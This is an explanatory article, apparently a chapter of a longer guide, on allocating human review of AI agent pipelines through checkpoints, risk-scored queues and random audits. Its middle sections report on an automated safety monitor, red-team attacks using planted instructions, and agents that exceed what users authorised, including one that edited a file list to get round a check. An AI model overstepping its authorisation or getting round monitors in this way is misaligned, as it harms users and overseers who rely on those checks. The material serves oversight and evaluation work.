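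Emadi also compared schedules on a simulated 20-step chain with three checkpoints. Spacing the checkpoints evenly made the worst-case error 40% to 47% lower than placing them at random or concentrating them at one end.

When some steps obscure the evidence more than others, the best schedule spaces checkpoints unevenly. Emadi's method sets a limit on how much signal may be lost between checkpoints, then places each checkpoint as late as the limit allows. This uses the fewest checkpoints possible within that limit.

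Suppose 70% of the signal in the claims pipeline survives each of the 15 reading steps, 95% survives each later step, and at least 20% must reach the next checkpoint. The method places checkpoints after steps 4, 8, 12 and 25. With four evenly spaced checkpoints, the signal from the first step would fall to about 6% before the next check.

Some processes need no checkpoints for this purpose. Emadi describes a semiconductor line with 50 stages and 10,000 test wafers. If 85% of the signal survives each stage, the final test can reveal problems up to about 47 stages back, so the line needs at least one checkpoint. If 90% survives, the test reaches back 72 stages, and the line needs none. A pipeline with many recorded outcomes may therefore need fewer checkpoints than one with few.

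These results concern how many runs a company must observe to tell which step failed, not how much money an error at that step would lose. An evenly spaced schedule might put a checkpoint just after the refund, where it would provide useful evidence about the agent but couldn't stop the payment. Since these checks are meant for learning about the agent, staff can do them after the run, as long as the agent's intermediate work is still available.

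### Why a good schedule can still miss the largest losses

The square-root rule and the method of Zhou and colleagues minimise time, so they treat an error as work to redo. With five-minute checks and one-minute steps, as before, and the claims agent's error rate of 0.5% per reversible step, the square-root rule gives a gap of 45 steps between checks. A whole claim has fewer steps than that, so the rule places no check before the end. By then the agent has paid the refund, and a wrong refund costs $5,000.

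Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method counts only time, and they suggest extending it to money and risk. They also propose mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the system seems. Such a checkpoint is a gate, and its position depends on the irreversible step rather than a spacing formula.

The calculations also assume that a reviewer who checks faulty work will see the error. In five of the 40 trials in which Zhou and colleagues watched people use agents, the person failed to identify an existing error. In two of these, the agent had booked a hotel that was slightly too expensive but well located, and it wasn't clear whether that was wrong. In the other three, people noticed that a dish in the cooking game had gone wrong but couldn't find the step where it started.

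The best gap between checks is shorter when reviewers miss some errors. If a reviewer catches 60% of errors at each check, the rest continue to the next one, and the agent has more work to redo. With checks *n* steps apart, an error wastes an average of (1/0.6 − 1/2)*n* ≈ 1.17*n* steps of work instead of 0.5*n*. In the 1% case, the best gap falls from 32 steps to about 21. This assumes that a reviewer who missed an error once is just as likely to catch it next time, which is optimistic if the error looks plausible. More frequent checks may also tire the reviewers and lower the catch rate further.

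At the claims office, reviewing each of the day's 100 claims at one set point would use the entire review budget. Suppose staff review each claim after step 27, when the agent has read the documents and worked out the refund. At a 60% catch rate, the check prevents 27 × 0.005 × 0.6 × $100 = $8.10 in losses from ordinary errors. If half of the wrong refunds begin with a misread form, it also prevents the $15 loss calculated earlier, for a total of $23.10.

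A gate before the refund averts $30 in losses. Even this comparison is generous to the checkpoint, because it assumes a clerk can review 27 steps as quickly and accurately as one. Moving the check to the end of the run would reduce the averted loss to at most $11.10, because only the 37 reversible steps could still be corrected.

Checkpoints are more useful where an early mistake could waste a lot of resources, such as a day of computing or a specialist's time. A review in the middle might then save more than a gate at the end. Checkpoints also suit work with no single dangerous step, such as a long report in which each chapter relies on the one before. But their timing is predictable, which matters if the agent or anyone else can behave differently when a review is due.

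The claims office can get part of the benefit of a checkpoint without adding another review. If the gate before the refund shows the agent's calculation as well as the claim form, the clerk can check the most important earlier work before the payment goes out. Reviewing the plan each time it changes would use only a few of the month's reviews.

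## Sending the riskiest steps to a person

A gate or checkpoint falls at the same point in every claim, whether or not anything looks wrong. But a refund to a bank account that changed yesterday is more likely to be wrong than one to an account the company has paid for ten years. A risk score ranks steps using such differences, so that staff can review the riskiest 100 of the day's 4,000.

### Turning scores into a queue

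Software first scores every step for risk, using rules, a model or both. The office then has to work out the error rate for each score, because a score of 9 out of 10 isn't a probability. If staff have reviewed 200 steps that scored 9 and found 12 errors, and they catch 60% of errors, then about 20 of those steps were wrong, or 10%.

The office then uses that chance to work out each step's averted loss, which can rank the steps very differently from suspicion alone.

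| Step | Chance of an error | Loss still preventable | Averted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock entry that doesn't match the delivery record | 30% | $100 | $18 |
| Damage figure read from a blurred form | 20% | $100 | $12 |
| Refund to an account that changed yesterday | 10% | $5,000 | $300 |
| Refund to a long-standing account | 0.5% | $5,000 | $15 |

Ordering the queue by the loss that review would prevent, rather than by suspicion, puts the refund to the changed account first instead of the stock entry. Even the routine refund comes before the blurred form. The form would move up if its figure went straight into a refund, because the preventable loss would then include that refund.

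The office can do only 100 reviews a day, and far more steps than that would be worth the $4 a review costs, so the daily limit determines the threshold. The office can't hold steps until evening to rank them all, but it can use data from recent weeks to set how much loss a review must avert so that about 100 steps a day exceed the threshold.

That threshold would flag more than 100 steps on nearly half of all days. If risky steps turn up independently, a threshold that flags 85 on average would overfill the queue on only about one day in 20. On quieter days, staff can use the spare reviews for steps just below the threshold.

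The benefit depends on how well the score separates wrong steps from sound ones. The office's 300 irreversible steps contain about three errors a day. Placing gates before 100 steps chosen without a score catches about one error and averts $3,000 in losses. If the score ranks two of the three errors among the 100 riskiest steps, placing the gates there averts $6,000.

### Why most flagged steps are harmless

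Suppose a pipeline takes 10,000 steps, of which 10 are harmful. The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode has two stages, and Anthropic reported false alarm rates of 8.5% for the first stage alone and 0.4% for both together. At those rates, the first stage alone would send about 850 harmless steps to human review, while both stages together would send about 40.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
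|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Harmless steps flagged | 849 | 40 |
| Harmful steps flagged | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Share of flagged steps that are harmful | 1.1% | 17% |

The first stage alone would flag 858 steps, about one in 92 of them harmful. Both stages together would flag 48, about one in six of them harmful. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of harmful steps that the check flags and *f* the false alarm rate, the harmful share of the queue is

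*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is as small as 0.1%, the false alarm rate largely determines the result.

The two-stage version misses one more harmful step in ten, but it prevents far more harm when the review budget is limited. If staff have time for 100 reviews and choose them at random from the first queue, they will see 1.1 harmful steps on average and stop 0.65 at a 60% catch rate. With the same time, they can review the entire second queue and stop five. The real gap is probably wider, because reviewers tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common.

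The choice would be closer if there were no limit on reviews. Reviewing the extra 810 steps in the first queue would cost $3,240 and stop about 0.6 more harmful steps. That would be worth the money only if a harmful step cost more than about $5,200.

### How the two-stage check works

Tools that only read or search run without auto mode's check. So do edits to files inside the project folder, because developers can inspect and undo those edits through version history. Most other actions go through the check, including system commands, web requests and changes outside the folder.

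The check is a language model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic removed the explanations because they could lead the check to a bad decision, and the results because they may contain planted instructions. But without them, the check can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the check can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

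In the first stage, the model answers yes or no without reasoning and is told to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it sees the same material in a second stage and is told to reason carefully before deciding. Reasoning about every action would take a lot of compute, and blocking everything the first stage flags would interrupt about one harmless action in 12. The second stage removes most of these false alarms with modest extra compute, because it runs only on flagged actions.

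When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person. A claims office could adapt this design by sending a clerk every step that the second stage flags.

Anthropic published its first results in March 2026. It measured the false alarm rates on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, and the miss rates on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. An employee had refused each of these 52 actions or somebody had flagged it later. The 17% miss rate represents about nine misses, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The two stages together missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

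In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but let the action through on weak evidence of permission. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A claims office could have the same problem if a manager wrote "please sort this out for Mrs Lee" and the agent took that as permission for a goodwill payment.

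### Later tests of the check

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into real coding runs. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the check mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the improved check on attacks Anthropic had not seen. The check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to defeat the check, so neither figure measures the miss rate in ordinary work.

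A second company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack agents with planted instructions. None succeeded against the three Anthropic models it tested in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's recent models without the check, so the check had little to prevent. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about automated checks in general. 19.03% of attacks succeeded when the model had full access, compared with 5.83% when OpenAI's own automatic reviewer was used.

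Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

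The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging, but Anthropic didn't assign sessions to the two modes at random. People who keep approving actions by hand may be working on live systems, where any mistake is serious. Counting only flagged sessions could also distort the comparison. Suppose the two modes had the same number of sessions, with 63 seriously harmful ones in each. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though harm was equally common. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the check itself reduced harm.

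### When the request is ambiguous

An independent test in April 2026 found a much higher miss rate. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that were harmless but often vague about what the agent should change. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, covers four routine tasks, such as deleting old files and cancelling jobs on a shared computer. In one request, the user says only that "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention", but the system also holds similarly named jobs that belong to other people.

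An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode attempted 253 actions that changed something. The researchers compared each action's targets with those the user had authorised.

| | Unsafe actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| The 160 actions that the check examined | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| The 93 file edits that skipped the check | 51 | 51 | 100% | 0% |

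The file edits explain part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17%. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it edited the project's list of files instead, which had the same effect and skipped the check. Anthropic exempts such edits because developers can review them later, but a later review is little help if another program acts on the list immediately.

Most of the gap remains when the file edits are left out, and it comes from the kind of action tested. Someone had already thought that each of Anthropic's 52 actions went too far. In AmPermBench, the right and wrong targets are similar, and a command to cancel a colleague's job looks just like a command to cancel the user's own. The check doesn't receive the results of earlier actions, so it often lacks the information to tell who owns what. Ji and colleagues say that the two miss rates come from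 different workloads and don't contradict each other.

The test covered one agent, with one run per request, and the check has changed since. A language model judged which actions were unsafe, although a person agreed with it on 44 of a sample of 50. Even with these limits, a company shouldn't apply a miss rate from one kind of work to another. If the claims office assumed a miss rate of 17% when the true rate was 70%, it would expect the check to let through fewer than two in ten wrong refunds, but the check would let through seven.

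Ambiguous requests cause problems for agents as well as for checks. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,208 requests and five combinations of agent and model, with no approvals. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. Agents acted on the wrong thing mainly because the target was unclear. Wording that made the stakes higher barely affected whether the agents went ahead.

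This suggests raising a step's risk score when its instruction could refer to more than one record. If an instruction mentions "Mr Patel's refund" and three open claims belong to customers called Patel, software can count the matches and raise the score without judging whether the agent picked the right one.

### Field trials of targeted review

The best evidence that scores can direct human attention well comes from MASAI, a trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and two radiologists read those that scored 10 while one read the rest.

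| | Score decides the number of readers | Two readers for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which is also the source for the first row. The trial's main measure was the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, because these include the ones that screening missed. The rate of these cancers was 12% lower with the score, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's target of ruling out a rise of 20% or more, but it wasn't enough to show an improvement.

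The radiologists could also see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images. Some of the extra cancers may therefore have been found because of the marks, not because of how the score allocated readers. A person still read every mammogram. The closest equivalent at the claims office would be one clerk checking every refund and a second clerk checking the riskiest, which its budget doesn't allow. MASAI supports using a score to assign second reviews, but it didn't test leaving low-scoring cases unread.

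Environmental inspectors in India left many cases almost uninspected. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. The experiment doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of factories and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. These factories complied only slightly better than the others. Inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on the random visits than on the visits officials chose themselves.

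The officials had no formal score, but they focused on the factories they expected to be dirtiest. Those could receive ten inspections a year, while half of all factories received less than one. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. Experienced staff at a claims office may have similar knowledge, such as which suppliers send unreadable forms, and a score should include it.

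Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, examined whether a model could choose workplaces to inspect better than existing rules. They used data from a programme in which OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, allocated some inspections at random. An average inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. The researchers estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a model predicted the largest benefit. Inspecting those with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

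Despite that last result, ranking by averted loss may still matter in the claims pipeline. The workplaces with the most injuries were largely the ones where inspections helped most, but mistakes at the pipeline's most error-prone steps cause some of its smallest losses. The gains for OSHA are also estimates from past data, since the agency didn't try the new rules. And an inspection can change how an employer behaves for years, while a gate stops only one step.

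### Harm that the score can't detect

A risk score can reflect only the information it is based on. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old files before rebuilding a program. The command deletes only temporary files in one project, but another project's settings make it delete the source code. A check that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases, because the text is identical.

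To measure the problem, the researchers built 102 dangerous tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. They paired each with a safe task that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. Their method, Caper, runs the command in an isolated copy of the system, records what changed and gives that record to a language model. The software keeps the changes if the model approves them and otherwise restores the earlier state.

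| | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode's check, run with an OpenAI model | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper in place of that check | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Making a text-based check stricter reduced harm, but telling dangerous tasks from their safe twins required a record of what had actually happened. With the full conversation but no record of effects, Caper's model let harm through in only 17.6% of dangerous tasks, but it also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Asking it to predict the effects reduced harm to 3.9% but didn't reduce the false alarms.

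The researchers designed these tasks to hide the harm, which favours their method. On 682 tasks from a different benchmark, where the harm was often less hidden, replacing auto mode's check with Caper reduced harmful outcomes from 14.8% to 10.0%. The method also needs a capable model to interpret the record. With a weaker model, the record reduced false alarms but not harm. Some effects, such as a bank transfer, can't be rehearsed safely.

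Other decisions are hard to detect because no rule forbids them. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, collected real coding sessions in which a user later objected to a choice the agent had made. They gave eight models only the record from before the objection and asked which decisions the user should verify. The models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 on the benchmark's 0-to-1 scale for identifying these decisions. Seven of the eight scored higher when software grouped each action with the request behind it and the response to it, but the best score was still only 0.52. A monitor at the claims office would probably also miss some choices a manager would question, such as leaving incomplete claims out of a monthly total.

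### Shared blind spots and changing errors

Human reviewers may miss the same risky steps that a score misses. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, people were less likely to stop the dangerous commands that the check had allowed than the ones it had blocked.

A shared source of information can cause such overlap. If the agent misreads a quantity, and the scoring software and the clerk both work from its summary, the refund will look correct to both. The office would do better to have a separate program calculate the refund again from the original form, then raise the score if the two amounts differ. The agent's mistake doesn't affect this second calculation, so it provides an independent signal, although a badly smudged form might still cause both the agent and the program to misread it.

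It also helps if the judgement comes from outside the agent. Wu and colleagues tested a system that shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets it undo them. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, but 35.3% of the tasks still ended in harm.

A score that works well can also get worse, for instance when customers start using a new form or the company updates its agent. In the earlier example of 10,000 steps, 17% of the steps flagged by the two-stage check were harmful. If that share fell to 9%, the queue alone might not show why.

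| Possible cause | Harmful steps | Harmful steps in the queue | Harmful steps missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent now makes half as many errors | 5 | About 4 | About 1 |
| The score no longer recognises many errors | 10 | 4 | 6 |

In both cases, reviewers see about four harmful steps among 44. A manager could easily mistake the second case for good news and cut the number of reviews.

Changing the scoring model also means setting a new threshold, because the new model's scores have a different meaning. Turan scored the same 125 agent actions with two models, weighting the worst kind of miss 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. Under that weighting, the best policy with the weaker model was to send every action to a person, while with the stronger model a few could safely run without review.

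### Disagreement about what is risky

A company trains or tests its score against past decisions about which steps were risky, and people may disagree about those decisions. For Turan, a language model imitated three reviewers. The pragmatic one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the cautious one labelled 45 safe. Their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Real reviewers might agree more or less, but if they differ to a similar degree, a score that matched one reviewer perfectly would look inaccurate to another, and no threshold would satisfy both.

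More data won't resolve a disagreement about policy. If some clerks regard a $50 goodwill payment as good service and others as an error, a manager has to decide which it is and write the decision down. Until then, such payments are unsuitable for testing either the score or the reviewers. The office can still send them to a supervisor, because it is reasonable to review a step on which experienced staff disagree.

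### Keeping some reviews outside the score

The office has to review some steps that it didn't select by score, so that it can notice blind spots or a deteriorating score. OSHA, for example, had allocated some inspections at random, so Johnson and colleagues could estimate what an inspection achieved at different kinds of workplace and then compare ways of choosing which workplaces to inspect. If officials had picked every workplace, it would have been hard to separate the effect of an inspection from their reasons for picking that workplace.

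The claims office could move ten of its 100 daily reviews from the bottom of the scored queue to randomly chosen irreversible steps below the threshold. In the earlier example, the top 100 irreversible steps contain two of the day's three errors, so each of the other 200 has a 0.5% chance of being wrong. Reviewing one of those before it runs averts an expected loss of $15. If a step just above the threshold has a 1% chance of being wrong, reviewing it averts an expected loss of $30, so moving ten reviews costs the office about $150 a day.

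The software should mix these ten steps into the ordinary queue and hide the scores. A clerk who knew that a refund had scored low might read it less carefully and miss errors.

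## Auditing a random sample

The ten random reviews in the claims office's queue cover only irreversible steps. To learn how often its agent makes errors of any kind, the office has to give every step a known chance of selection, including steps nobody thought to score. Most reviews in this wider sample can be audits.

If 100 of a pipeline's 4,000 daily steps are chosen at random for audit, each step has a 2.5% chance of selection. The error rate in any one sample may be too high or too low by chance, but on average it equals the error rate of the whole pipeline, which makes it an unbiased estimate. Unpredictable inspection may also deter misconduct.

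Even a perfect risk score can't provide such an estimate by itself. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) illustrates this with items whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and exactly match their true values, so the true average is 0.5. If a company reviews every item above 0.5 and a tenth of the rest, the average of its reviews is 0.70. More reviews in the same proportions don't bring that average closer to 0.5.

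### How many audits it takes to find one error

Suppose a share *p* of steps contain an error. A randomly chosen step is sound with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent choices are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one error, that probability has to fall to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

The clerk also has to notice the error. If the clerk notices a fraction *c* of the errors in audited items, each audit finds an error with probability *pc*, so *pc* replaces *p* in the formula.

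| Share of steps with an error | Audits needed if reviewers catch everything | At a 60% catch rate | At a 13.6% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 498 | 2,202 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 | 22,026 |

Suppose 1% of items contain an error and reviewers audit 100 random items a day. Perfect reviewers would need about three days to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Reviewers who catch 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, would need about 22 days.

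Researchers use the same formula when they look for disease in animals. *Baseline molecular surveillance of monkeypox virus in wildlife and exotic animals* describes tests on 1,248 stored samples from Thailand. If 0.5% of the animals had carried the virus, that many samples would have had a 99.8% chance of including at least one positive. At 0.1%, the chance would have been 71%.

### What a clean sample shows

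If *n* audits find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*. This shortcut, known as the rule of three, works because ln(0.05) is about −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials in which nobody suffered a particular side effect, and warns that finding no cases doesn't prove the drug is safe.

After 300 clean audits, the claims office could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of steps contain an error, if its clerks caught every error in the steps they audited. If they caught only 60% of errors, the limit would rise to 3 / (0.6 × 300), or about 1.7%.

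Finding one error in 300 audits doesn't show that the error rate is above 1%. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* makes this point about testing for disease. Even at a true rate of 0.2%, a sample of 300 would include at least one error 45% of the time, so an office that stopped its pipeline after every such finding would often stop it unnecessarily.

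Measuring the error rate takes far more audits than finding one error. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, calculates that a vet needs to test 545 cattle to measure a disease's prevalence to within three percentage points when about 15% of cattle have it. By the same formula, measuring a 1% error rate to within 0.2 points takes about 9,500 audits, or 95 days of the office's whole budget, even if reviewers make no mistakes. An office can therefore show with fairly few audits that errors are uncommon, but it needs thousands to tell whether the rate is 0.8% or 1.2%.

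False alarms can distort the count as well. If 1% of steps are wrong and clerks catch 60% of those but also flag 1% of sound steps, they report errors in 1.59% of the sample, and most of the reports are false. The office can correct for this:

error rate = (share reported − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate) = (0.0159 − 0.01) / (0.6 − 0.01) = 1%.

A second clerk could also check every reported error, which takes little time because there are so few.

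A larger sample doesn't compensate for errors that reviewers miss. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a sample of tax returns to estimate how much income people fail to report. According to *Tax Gap*, a 2024 report by the US Government Accountability Office, the audits for 2014 to 2016 implied that individuals underpaid by $145 billion a year. The IRS then estimated what its best examiners would have found on the same returns, which raised the figure to $278 billion. Officials said they didn't know whether this correction was too large or too small. The correction leaves out anything that every examiner misses, and the IRS can't test it by auditing a taxpayer twice. The claims office can test its own correction by planting known errors or by giving the same step to two clerks.

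PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard from the board that oversees company auditors in the United States, points out that sampling recorded items can't reveal unrecorded ones. If the agent never opens a customer's letter, its log contains no faulty step to audit. The office should therefore start some audits from the incoming mail and check that each letter led to a claim.

### A separate sample for each kind of step

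In the claims pipeline, 7.5% of steps are irreversible, so a day's 100 random audits include seven or eight of them. At that rate, the office needs 40 days to audit 299 irreversible steps. It can reach that number sooner by drawing a separate sample from each row of its step table. The PCAOB recommends grouping similar items because this reduces the sample size needed, and says auditors should individually examine any item too important to sample.

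The office then has to weight the results. Over 20 working days, the agent takes 74,000 reversible and 6,000 irreversible steps. The clerks audit 1,000 of each and find three errors among the reversible steps and six among the irreversible ones. Each audited reversible step represents 74 reversible steps, and each audited irreversible step represents six irreversible ones.

| | Steps | Audited | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors, at a 60% catch rate |
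|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 74,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 74 | 3 × 74 / 0.6 = 370 |
| Irreversible | 6,000 | 1,000 | 6 | 6 | 6 × 6 / 0.6 = 60 |

The total is 430 errors, or 0.54% of all steps. Without the weights, nine errors in 2,000 audits would give an estimate of 600, because irreversible steps make up half of the sample but only a small part of the work.

Dividing items into groups and sampling each one separately doesn't always make an estimate more precise. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped AI models' answers to a multiple-choice test by the models' stated confidence. That confidence was often badly wrong, but this didn't bias the estimate, because the researchers used it only to form groups. With 200 checked answers, they estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy with a typical error of 2.5 percentage points when each group's share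 of the sample matched its share of all the answers. Taking the same number from every group raised the error to 4.6 points, which is worse than the error of about 2.8 points from an ordinary random sample of 200.

Equal samples from each kind of step make more sense when a company wants to know each kind's error rate, or when errors in a small group of steps do much more harm.

An AI judge could check many more answers, but people still have to measure how often the judge is wrong. Choi and colleagues tried 56 pairings of a judge with another model on this test. Even if the judge's work cost nothing, only six pairings needed fewer human checks than direct auditing. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have taken four times as many human checks as direct auditing. When most answers are right, a judge can achieve high accuracy by accepting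 nearly everything, which reveals little about the wrong answers.

Grouping can also yield too few errors to study. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), people reviewed agent transcripts that software had flagged and others that it hadn't. The researchers wanted 100 confirmed violations but struggled to find that many, so their estimate of how many violations the software caught was imprecise.

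### Weighting reviews chosen by a score

The same weighting works when steps have different chances of selection. The office counts each error it finds as one divided by the step's chance of selection.

In the example queue, staff review the 90 riskiest irreversible steps each day and ten random ones from the other 210. Over 100 days, at the error rates assumed for that queue, they would catch about 114 errors among the risky steps and three among the random ones. A simple average over the reviewed steps, corrected for the 60% catch rate, gives an error rate of 1.95%. This is too high because risky steps are overrepresented in the sample. Each randomly chosen step represents 21 steps, so each of the three errors should count 21 times. The weighted estimate is (114 + 63) / 0.6 = 295 errors in 30,000 steps, or 0.98%, close to the true rate of 1%.

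Three of the errors found account for more than a third of that estimate, and finding one more or one fewer like them would change it by 35 errors. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) handles such large weights by dividing by the sum of the weights actually drawn, which makes the results steadier but slightly biased. No weight can correct for steps that had no chance of selection, such as file edits that a company exempts from all checks.

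Choosing audits mainly by where errors occurred in the past can make estimates less accurate if the errors move. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) simulated a change that didn't show in the visible records and compared ways of choosing about 100 records to audit, all with the correct weights. The estimates' typical error was 15% larger when past errors guided the audits than when every record had the same chance of being audited. The 95% intervals contained the true value 89% of the time with guided audits and 94% of the time with equal chances.

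### Sampling by the amount at stake

Financial auditors often sample dollars instead of transactions. In monetary unit sampling, every recorded dollar has the same chance of selection, so a $1,000 refund is ten times as likely to enter the sample as a $100 one. An auditor can add up the day's refunds in order and select the refund containing every 2,000th dollar, counting from a random start. On a day with $40,000 in refunds, this selects 20 individual dollars and always includes any refund of $2,000 or more.

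To estimate the share of money paid out wrongly, the clerk works out what fraction of each selected refund was wrong and averages the fractions. If the agent paid $420 instead of $240, the fraction is 180/420, or 43%. If one of 200 selected dollars came from that refund and the rest came from correct refunds, the clerk would estimate that about 0.2% of the money was overpaid.

This method can also stop early. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) describes auditors who update their estimate after each transaction and finish once it is precise enough.

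But the recorded amount isn't always the amount at stake. If the agent wrongly rejects a claim, the refund is $0 and can't be selected. A refund of $42 that should have been $420 has only a small chance of being selected. AccountingTools' *Monetary unit sampling definition* says auditors test zero and negative balances separately, and the claims office should do the same with rejected claims. Orders to destroy goods also need their own sample because they involve no payment.

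### Checking more when errors appear

A fixed number of audits is too many when the agent works well and too few when it doesn't. In 1943, Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, published a plan for factories that adjusts automatically. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out the steps:

1. Check every item until *i* items in a row are sound.
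2. Then check only a random fraction *f* of the items.
3. After finding a faulty item, return to checking everything.

In the long run, the share of items that the factory inspects is

*f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)ⁱ).

For *i* = 50 and *f* = 10%, the plan works out as follows:

| Error rate | Average length of full checking | Average length of sampling | Share inspected | Error rate after inspection |
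|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 57 items | 2,000 items | 12% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 65 items | 1,000 items | 16% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 240 items | 200 items | 59% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 1,930 items | 100 items | 96% | 0.4% |

The error rate after inspection never exceeds about 2.2%, because a worse process triggers more inspection. This limit holds only if inspectors correct the errors they find, so at the claims office these reviews would have to be gates. If the office used the plan for its 100 daily refunds, it would fit the budget. Clerks would check about 16 refunds a day at a 1% error rate and about 59 at 5%.

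Dodge's plan assumes that inspectors notice every fault. If 5% of refunds contain an error and clerks catch only 60% of those errors, they would detect errors in 3% of the refunds they check. They would inspect 34% of refunds, compared with 59% if they caught every error, and 4% of all refunds would go out wrong instead of 2%. Missed errors reach the customer and also keep the plan in its sampling phase.

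The limit also assumes a steady error rate. *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (Lieberman, 1953) proved that a much weaker limit holds without this assumption. With the same settings, it is 15% instead of 2.2%. Errors would reach that limit only if they arrived at the worst possible moments.

A sudden change is more likely. If the error rate on refunds jumped to 5% during sampling, the office would process 598 refunds, by the first formula, before it had a 95% chance of checking a wrong one. That would take six working days, or ten if reviewers catch 60% of the wrong refunds they check.

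A single error sends staff back to checking everything, which may be the hardest part for them. Dodge and a colleague later proposed returning to full checks only if a second error appears soon after the first. In a further version, inspectors also check the four items after an error, in case the process has suddenly become worse.

### When to stop auditing

Election officials face a similar decision about how many ballots to check. In a risk-limiting audit, they draw paper ballots at random and work out how strongly the sample supports the announced result. They stop once the evidence is strong enough and otherwise keep drawing, if necessary until they have counted every ballot. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the procedure fails to correct a wrong outcome.

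*Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) argues that the size of the first sample matters less than a sound rule for deciding whether to enlarge it. Confirming a clear result usually takes few ballots. In *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018), Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues calculated that, if the reported margins in the 2016 US presidential election were correct, checking about 1% of ballots would have had at least a 99% chance of confirming the result in 42 states at a 5% risk limit.

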